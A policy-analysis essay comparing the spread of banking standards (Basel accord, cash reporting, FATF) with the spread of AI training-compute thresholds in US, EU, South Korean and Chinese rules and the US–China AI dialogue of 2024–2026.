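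Britain and the United States meant their 1987 agreement on bank capital to grow. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) defined capital and sorted a bank's assets into five groups by risk, but set no minimum ratio of capital to assets. The regulators intended to publish a minimum later and hoped that other countries would follow their approach. A week after the proposal, a member of parliament asked whether others would, and the minister Ian Stewart called the accord "an important advance towards establishing common international standards", according to Hansard's *International Banking Supervision*.

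In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from twelve countries that met in Switzerland, set a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent for international banks. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord, gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach that ratio. The accord was not a treaty, and each country decided how to bring it into its own rules.

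### Eight per cent of what?

The Basel Accord compares a bank's capital with its assets after weighting them for risk. An invented bank might have these assets, in millions of dollars:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 340 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks, under a year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
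| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of its weighted total of $500 million, or $40 million. At least half must be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. If the bank has only $36 million, it can raise another $4 million from investors. Or it can replace $50 million of loans to companies with government bonds, which lowers the weighted total to $450 million and the requirement to $36 million.

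The weights matter as much as the ratio. The 1987 proposal gave home mortgages no lower weight, and it weighted longer-term government bonds at 25 per cent as a rough allowance for changes in interest rates. If the bonds had more than a year to run, the same assets would have a weighted total of $670 million under that proposal, and 8 per cent of that is about $54 million.

### Shared fear or market power?

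The US–UK accord immediately set off negotiations among the other members of the Basel Committee. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argued in 1989 that each regulator was tempted to loosen its rules to help its own banks, but that lax rules everywhere made a crisis more likely. In his account, regulators were able to agree because they shared an understanding of this danger and because the United States and Britain led the effort. One bank's failure could quickly damage many lenders, since claims on other banks averaged about 58 per cent of total assets between 1983 and 1997, according to *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001).

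Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that not every party gained. In their account, American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and agreement came only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo. Simmons notes that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework because they feared their banks might otherwise fail to meet the standards in New York and London.

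The accord's stated aims, to make the banking system sounder and to reduce competitive inequality between banks from different countries, fit both explanations. Its details suggest that Japan had some influence. Japanese banks held many shares that they had bought long before at low prices. The US–UK proposal had left the hidden gains on such shares out of its main measure of capital, but the Basel Accord let banks count 45 per cent of them. A bank that had paid $20 million for shares now worth $120 million could add $45 million to its capital. If the shares then lost half their value, it could add only $18 million. Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992, so the concession turned out to be worth much less than it had seemed.

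Japan won a concession on the terms, but it could not necessarily have refused an accord. Once New York and London had a common standard, Japanese banks would probably have lost business if Japan had kept separate national rules. Market power therefore seems the better explanation for why the other large economies agreed so quickly, although fear of a banking crisis made a stricter standard easier to defend.

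The many countries outside the Committee had no part in this bargain. Simmons cites a survey of 129 countries in which all had some capital requirement and 92 per cent reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. She explains the spread mainly by reputation. A bank can't easily judge the quality of a foreign bank's loans before lending to it, but it can ask whether that bank meets the Basel standard. The governor of the central bank of Australia, which was not a member, said that once the large economies had adopted the requirements, banks elsewhere risked looking "somewhat inferior". Even countries that found the standard very expensive adopted it. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia began to phase in the 8 per cent ratio, although rebuilding its banks' capital was estimated to cost nearly 15 per cent of GDP.

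The International Monetary Fund also pressed borrowing countries to adopt the rules, but Simmons thinks this mattered less than the market. She acknowledges that the survey may overstate compliance, because a country can adopt a ratio on paper without enforcing it.

There is a strong case for calling this spillover, because the Basel Accord kept the 1987 proposal's five risk weights and changed only one, from 25 to 20 per cent. Countries outside the Committee then copied its 8 per cent minimum capital ratio. But the Committee had been working towards common standards for several years before 1987, and the European Community was developing its own ratio. An international standard might well have emerged without the 1987 proposal, perhaps later and with different weights.

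### The ratio stayed while the calculation changed

The Basel Committee extended the accord in 1996 to cover losses from changes in market prices. In 2004 it issued a much longer revision, Basel II, which let large banks estimate some risks with their own models if their supervisors approved. Basel III followed in 2010, after the global financial crisis. All three kept the 8 per cent minimum.

The same percentage could now require very different amounts of capital. Suppose the invented bank's model reduced the average weight on its company loans from 100 to 60 per cent. Its weighted assets would fall from $500 million to $340 million, and its requirement from $40 million to about $27 million. Basel III kept the 8 per cent total but raised the minimum for common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of weighted assets. It also added a buffer above the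 total.

Negotiators had good reason to keep the headline figure of 8 per cent. It was a focal point because everyone already expected it, and negotiators could raise or lower the actual requirement by changing the risk weights or the definition of capital. Most of the changes between 1988 and 2010 did not alter the 8 per cent figure.

Wide adoption didn't guarantee that the rule worked well. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation*, written during the Basel II negotiations, argues that the existing accord encouraged banks to take more risk without holding more capital. A loan to a weak company, for instance, had the same weight as one to a strong company but usually earned more interest.

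### Why few countries copied the $10,000 rule

The US Treasury set its threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank has to file a report only when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day.

In 1988 Congress tried to extend the rule to foreign banks. The Kerry Amendment told the Treasury to negotiate with other governments so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000 and share information in drug investigations. If a bank refused, the president could bar it from the American system for clearing payments. Simmons reports that the plan produced few results. The Treasury opposed it, and American officials feared that other countries would retaliate against US banks or build their own clearing systems.

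By 2001 few countries had adopted comprehensive cash reporting. Simmons contrasts cash reporting with bank capital rules, where a country gained by copying the leading financial centres. A country that copied the cash rule could lose customers to places that kept their banking secret, and each country that adopted it made secrecy more profitable in the rest. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious customers threatened the country's competitiveness.

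Australia and Canada introduced reporting of large cash transactions, with thresholds of 10,000 of their own dollars. Both currencies were worth less than the American dollar at the time, so if the two countries were following the United States, they copied the number rather than its value. From July 2027 the European Union will prohibit cash payments above €10,000 in business transactions. There is no sign that its drafters took the figure from the American rule, and they may have chosen it because it is a simple, round number.

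### From drug money to weapons

In July 1989, the leaders of the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to keep drug profits out of the financial system. It had 16 members and a temporary mandate. In 1990 it issued 40 non-binding recommendations, and the next year experts from its members began reviewing how well other members were carrying them out.

*FATF*, by Belgium's financial intelligence unit (CTIF-CFI), dates the first extension to 1996, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) expanded its scope from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes. That year it also required members to make banks report suspicious transactions. The main reporting systems already existed by then, since *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an official history, records that 19 members had such a duty in 1994. This fits the capacity mechanism, because an office that could analyse reports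 about drug money could handle reports about fraud at little extra cost. Covering drugs alone was also difficult in practice, because a bank clerk who notices a strange deposit usually can't tell which crime produced it.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the next extension. Seven weeks later, on 29 and 30 October, FATF held an emergency meeting in Washington. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF cracks down on terrorist financing* (2001) describes how FATF added terrorist financing to its mission and issued new standards. The UN Security Council had already ordered every country to criminalise terrorist financing in September, so governments would have acted without FATF. They could act faster and more uniformly because FATF already had members, reviewers and reporting offices. But the system was imperfectly suited to the task, because governments had designed it for drug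 profits, which were far larger than the roughly $500,000 that FATF estimates the attackers spent.

In 2004 FATF's members renewed its mandate for a record eight years, partly because of its added work on terrorism, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004). In 2012 FATF added the financing of weapons of mass destruction to its remit, in response to concern about Iran and North Korea. The Security Council had again acted first, by imposing financial sanctions on both countries. In 2019 ministers made FATF's mandate permanent.

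FATF used pressure to spread its rules to countries that had not asked for them. For several years Turkey was the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, and it changed its law after FATF sanctioned it. FATF also published a list of countries with seriously inadequate rules and urged banks to avoid doing business there. In 2000 the list included Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and nine island states. Russia reformed its laws and became a member in June 2003. By 2019 FATF had 38 members, and together with nine regional bodies its network covered 205 countries and territories.

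Many of these governments did little more than pass the required laws. According to FATF's own history, reviews in the 2000s found a "tick-box approach", and some authorities could not use the reports they collected. The regime's scope and membership had grown faster than its ability to catch criminals.

### What fifty years of inflation did

The American threshold is still $10,000, but inflation has greatly reduced its value. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that $10,000 when the rule began was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. The number of reports rose by about 62 per cent between the 2002 and 2023 fiscal years, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

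GAO also found that law enforcement agencies used only a small share of the reports, but investigators still want to be able to search them. The IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) counts an average of 866,178 searches a year by its criminal investigators. Agencies have little reason to give up any of the reports, since they can search them for free while banks bear most of the cost of filing them.

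The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that a Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House bill introduced in March 2025 had proposed the same amount. America's Credit Unions (2025), a lobby group that supports the House bill, says government officials raised possible concerns about a higher threshold at a meeting on the subject. The threshold was still $10,000 in May 2026, according to congressional testimony by Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute. After inflation, the proposed $30,000 would be worth less than half the original threshold.

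Like a fixed compute threshold, the $10,000 rule has come to cover far more activity without a vote by legislators.

### What AI lacks

Simmons's comparison of capital rules and money laundering rules suggests that AI developers may gain little from reporting their compute. A high capital ratio reassures a bank's customers, so a bank has a reason to meet the standard even if its government doesn't insist. Customers can't learn from a compute report whether a model is safe, and the report may reveal plans that the developer wanted to keep secret. Developers might gain more from reporting if it came with credible safety tests. Without such a benefit, compute reporting looks more like the $10,000 rule, which spread little despite American pressure.

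That pressure depended on foreign banks' need for access to American and British markets. When Simmons wrote, about 85 per cent of foreign exchange transactions involved the US dollar, and New York and London had the world's largest stock markets. The nearest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips. But the United States already restricts China's access for security reasons, so it has less to withhold, and it would be reluctant to offer the chips as a reward. Stronger restrictions would also give China more reason to develop its own chips. American officials had a similar concern in 1988, when they feared that other countries would build their own clearing systems.

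The Basel Committee had met since 1974, so its members already knew each other when the United States and Britain published their proposal. The members were central bankers and supervisors with power over the banks in their own countries, and they could often change the rules without a treaty or a new law. AI has few comparable officials. Several governments have AI safety institutes, but most cannot compel a developer to open its records, and the network of institutes that began in November 2024 did not include China.

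The founding members of the Basel Committee were mostly allies. Japan and the United States competed for banking business, but neither expected the other to gain a military advantage from a disclosure about bank capital. Rivals can take part in a technical regime, as Russia and China have in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which officials from both countries have chaired. But both joined years after the United States and its allies had written the first rules, and FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. In a US–China agreement on compute, the rivals would have to write the first rules together.

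## Have AI compute thresholds already spread from one law to another?

The same two compute thresholds keep appearing in AI laws and drafts, although no equivalent of the Basel Committee promotes them. US Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. European negotiators agreed on 10^25 about six weeks later. Since then, 10^26 has appeared in US export controls, US state laws, a draft US federal law and a South Korean decree.

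| Text | FLOP | What it triggers | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Licence to export a model's parameters | Openly published models exempt; exceptions for close allies | Withdrawn May 2025 |
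| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Public safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue test for the framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Revenue test for framework and audits | Passed; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
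| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | Risk management, with results reported to the ministry | Further risk criteria | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| China's TC260 framework (2024) | None given | Registration | Also covers certain industries | Non-binding; revised September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Framework, incident reports, audits every six months | Revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for framework and audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
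| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission can also designate smaller models | Applies since August 2025 |

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the three state laws and the federal draft define a frontier model in largely the same way. A company's duties still depend heavily on the other conditions. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the 2023 order, it would have had to report the run to the federal government. In California, it must publish a report when it releases the model and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Under the federal draft, it would have none of these duties, because its revenue is below $50 million. If the run had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only the European rules would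 apply, and only if the company offered the model in Europe.

### A Chinese threshold without a number

Some writers count China among the countries converging on 10^26. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), first published in Forbes, places a special tier for advanced systems in China's TC260 framework "near the same marker" as South Korea's. TC260 is China's cybersecurity standards committee.

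TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) does not support the claim that compute thresholds have spread from one law to another. It recommends registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but gives no figure. The phrase may not refer to training, since a system's computing capacity could also mean the hardware it runs on. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes Version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law.

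The committee's later work has concentrated on how people use AI. The 2025 revision of its framework sorts risks into five levels by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A later draft standard also has five levels, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Chinese policy circles have discussed compute thresholds, but this does not show that China has adopted the American one. If China agreed with the United States on a threshold of 10^26, it would therefore be accepting a foreign number rather than extending one of its own.

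### How 10^26 reached the states

Two laws can use the same threshold without one having influenced the other. Regulators like powers of ten, and only a few such numbers were plausible in 2023. Legislators may also have used a common source. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 as an example three months before the executive order.

The wording is better evidence that the threshold spread. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers train large language models mostly with floating-point arithmetic, so the mention of integers is unusual. The California state senator Scott Wiener used the same phrase in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. He left the order's lower threshold for biological models out of both bills.

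New York followed California more openly. Its legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments modelled on SB 53, and she presented the result as a common benchmark for leading technology states. Developers had a reason to welcome this, because a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather measure its compute once than apply a different definition in each state.

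The Great American AI Act takes still more from California. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a draft in June 2026. FPF notes that the draft would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury. California has the same two deadlines, while New York and Illinois use 72 hours. Nothing about AI accidents makes 15 days the natural choice, so copying is by far the most likely explanation.

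### Why South Korea chose the higher number

South Korea is the only country outside the United States that appears to have taken its 10^26 threshold from American rules. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 but left the threshold to a decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT explained in a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, that it set 10^26 after considering foreign regulation, and gave the American standard as its example. An attachment lists the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 side by side.

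California's law cannot have been the original source, however. The ministry announced 10^26 on 17 September, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which reported the announcement, attributes the number to a US national security memorandum. Whichever American text the officials used, they announced the number eight months after Donald Trump revoked the executive order that introduced it.

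The South Korean ministry borrowed little from the American texts besides the number 10^26. Its threshold covers training compute of "at least" that amount, while the American texts use "greater than". Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice with further risk-based criteria, and the ministry's release indicates that compute alone would not decide whether a system is covered. The duties come from the Korean Act and, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), include risk management and user protection across a system's whole life.

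These duties go beyond reporting, but the penalties are small. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government can impose it only on a company that ignores an order to correct a breach. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The ministry knew both thresholds and chose the higher one, 10^26, which covered fewer models, saying it wanted the minimum necessary regulation. In September 2025, officials also believed that no model had reached 10^26, although the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were above it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the compute used to train the largest models takes about 20 months to grow from 10^25 to 10^26.

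The American example may have made South Korea's rule weaker. Parliament had already decided to have a threshold, and the obvious alternative to the American figure of 10^26 was the EU's, which is a tenth as high. Without a well-known higher number, the ministry would have found it harder to present 10^26 as the international norm. It might still have chosen that figure to protect Korean developers, in which case the American precedent only gave it a justification.

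### Europe's number has not travelled

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

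*如何知道一个人工智能系统是否会强大到构成了安全隐患*, the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba's version of a September 2024 news article, says the EU followed Joe Biden in measuring compute. The timing allows for that, because negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after Biden's executive order. But the two thresholds had different purposes. The Commission explained that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whereas Biden's officials chose a number above any model then known.

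The American order may have encouraged the Europeans to use compute, or both governments may have listened to the same researchers. Either way, the EU shows that a government could set a compute threshold without copying the American number. The order probably had a narrower effect, which was to make 10^26 the starting point for later American and Korean drafters.

Companies outside Europe often adopt EU rules to keep their access to the market, and foreign legislatures sometimes copy them, but neither has made 10^25 FLOP a common legal threshold elsewhere. A developer can follow the EU's rules for the models it offers there without wanting the same rules at home, and a government that wants to attract developers has a reason to prefer a higher threshold. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korean officials claimed their country was the first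 to pass legal safety duties for frontier AI, although the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP had already applied for five months.

### From confidential reports to independent audits

The duties attached to 10^26 have changed much more than the number. Under Biden's order, companies reported privately to the government, sometimes about training runs they had only planned. California instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess catastrophic risks, what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level, and how they will prevent theft of the model's parameters. They must also publish a report for every new model, covering its intended uses and the restrictions on them.

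Illinois's bill would add independent audits, and the federal draft would require developers to use auditors licensed by the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the auditors would check whether a large developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk enough. FPF reports that the first audit would be due within a year of the law's enactment, with others every six months after that. Auditors would see unredacted material, so they might also be able to check a company's compute figures, which governments have so far had to accept without verification.

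This resembles the functional pressure that Haas found in the coal and steel community. Once a company has published a framework, people will ask whether the company is following it, and someone has to check. The audits also depend on the earlier duty, because an auditor can't check compliance with a framework that doesn't exist.

But California legislators wanted audits before any state required a framework. They passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it, and Wiener then wrote SB 53 without those duties. The growth in requirements since 2025 therefore partly restores what the veto removed. Frameworks may have made audits easier to accept, or legislators may simply have passed the easier measure first.

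Fear of AI had also grown. According to a commentary by LawAI, a research institute, Trahan wrote that she decided to support the federal bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. Illinois passed its bill and Trump signed an executive order on AI security within a few weeks of the draft. This fear could explain all three, but it would not explain why the draft repeats California's deadlines.

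Even the move to audits has been uneven. Virginia considered a licensing system for auditors like the one in the federal draft, but its legislature opted for a study instead. The federal draft would bar lawsuits against auditors over losses caused by models they had audited. That would make auditors easier to recruit but remove one reason for them to be careful. The government could still revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or used obsolete methods.

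American law no longer has the duty that Biden's order began with, which was to tell the government about large training runs. None of the main duties that FPF compares requires a company to report a run before it starts. Compute now mainly determines which companies must publish documents and disclose accidents. In the EU, by contrast, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Two governments that wanted to notify each other of large runs would find a closer precedent in the revoked order or the EU law than in any later American law.

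### Did the order show that reporting works?

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office, but its supporters can still argue, with some evidence, that it set a precedent by showing that a government can run a reporting system. The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, and in January 2024 the White House announced that it had compelled developers to report. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

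This was a very easy test. The system operated for about a year. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not judge how complete they were. Laoyaoba's article says that no publicly available model had reached 10^26 by September 2024, although some companies had probably begun to build one. The officials dealt with a handful of large American companies, most of which had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. They learned that such companies would answer questions, but had little chance to find out whether a company with something to hide would report honestly.

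There is little sign that later drafters relied on experience with the American federal reporting system. The Korean ministry cited the American threshold without mentioning how the reporting had gone. In California, developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which had no part in the federal system.

Some federal capacity survived in a different office. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute just after the order, mainly to test models and write guidelines. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The federal draft would send incident reports to the center and put it in charge of licensing auditors. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A new reporting system could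 use the center's staff, even though Trump had ended the old reporting system.

The order is therefore a good example of a focal point, but it provides little evidence of whether officials can administer a compute threshold. The European and Californian systems should provide much better evidence, because they have the force of legislation and cover models that now exist.

### An export licence at the same number

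In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips and required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations.

Within fifteen months, the same administration had used the threshold it introduced for reporting to trigger a licence requirement as well. The licence covered only where a finished model could go, so a company could still train a model of any size without permission. A government worried about where a reporting threshold might lead could reasonably cite this case, though the licence's limited scope makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

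The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule imposing the stricter duty, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements. Officials objected mainly to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule divided countries into tiers. The episode shows that an administration can quickly reuse a compute threshold for a stricter purpose, and that its successor can easily undo the change when it rests only on executive power.

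### Voluntary tests and the fight over state law

Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies instead on a voluntary system, according to GCSP. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to covered models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing or clearance. It goes further than Biden's order by letting officials examine the model itself instead of reading a company's test results, although a company could refuse them access.

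Other federal politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, then a five-year version, before the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The draft Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect general laws or rules on how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) discusses both this override and the draft's transparency and audit duties. The override would probably affect California, New York and Illinois most. FPF warns that courts may struggle to separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains a model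 before releasing it.

This is partly a backlash against the states' own AI rules. Without them, Obernolte would have had much less to override. LawAI says he tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state rules. The draft that he and Trahan eventually produced combines the override with frameworks, incident reports and audits, linking the two issues as in the earlier examples. Companies would accept national rules in return for escaping separate state ones, and supporters of regulation would get nationwide audits.

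If Congress passed the whole draft, California's requirements would largely survive as federal law, with audits added, and the states could regulate development again after three years. If it passed only the override of state law, most of the duties that American law attaches to the 10^26 threshold would disappear for those three years.

The draft would also have American officials form coalitions to promote AI standards developed in the United States. According to the summary from Trahan's office, China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with WTO rules. Even if the draft made the 10^26 threshold national law, it would also make it harder for American officials to include China in work on standards.

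## Have the US–China talks on AI widened since 2024?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in California the previous November. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Some people favoured trading "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease those controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Nothing came of the idea, and the two governments issued no joint statement.

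In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written summaries of the meeting. The White House summary added, more vaguely, that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

Sources disagree on whether the Geneva dialogue led to the Lima statement. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says it did, while Singer says Geneva brought no meaningful progress. The Americans were already asking for such a statement before Geneva. Twelve days earlier, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment on nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France had made. The promise also required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a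 machine launch its missiles. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

### From Beijing to an incident channel

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

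Bessent also doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading the AI race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote during the summit that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

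The first exchange that either government reported came on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. The Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. At the meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that China had not yet said whether it would accept.

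Xi visited the White House on 24 September. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments announced their agreement over the next two days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ in a few details.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
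|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably agreed on the wording and let each side choose its own term for AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version kept "AI". The difference is harmless for now, but it could cause trouble if one government later argued that an "SI incident" had to involve an exceptionally powerful system.

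The presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the incident channel was the only new commitment in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear two months later, when the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, which is weaker than agreeing to establish one.

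### A military understanding that only one side describes

Bessent set out a wider agenda before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the new dialogue there.

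The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed more specifically that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not respond to a request for more detail.

The Chinese account is more general. On AI, the Xinhua report carried by Global Times mentions only Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for human control, not military decisions. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, says China's Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems either. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may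 have applied a general remark about human control to military decisions, the case that interested him most.

If Bessent's account is right, the subject has widened since Lima, from nuclear weapons to all major military actions. But the military understanding is weaker in form, because it rests on what one official said on television, whereas both governments put the nuclear statement in writing.

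A breach of the commitment on "major military action" would also be harder to identify than a breach of one on nuclear weapons. The term could mean almost anything, whereas a decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and easy to identify. Nobody has said how much human involvement would be enough. If a commander approves an operation in the morning and 500 drones then choose their own targets for six hours, a human was involved in the decision to attack but not in choosing any of the targets. Centrum.cz asks whether that would suffice or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. These questions have practical consequences because the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before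 the summit.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's position in Shenzhen with Xi's, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". But afterwards he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to a deal between the two countries. Neither government has published any such guardrails.

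### Did the nuclear statement lead to the military understanding?

The case for spillover rests mainly on the resemblance between the Lima statement and the understanding Bessent described. Both keep a human in charge of a military decision, and the later one covers more weapons. Chinese experts also treated Lima as something to build on. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the nuclear consensus to Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. But the understanding Bessent described added no countries and no such methods.

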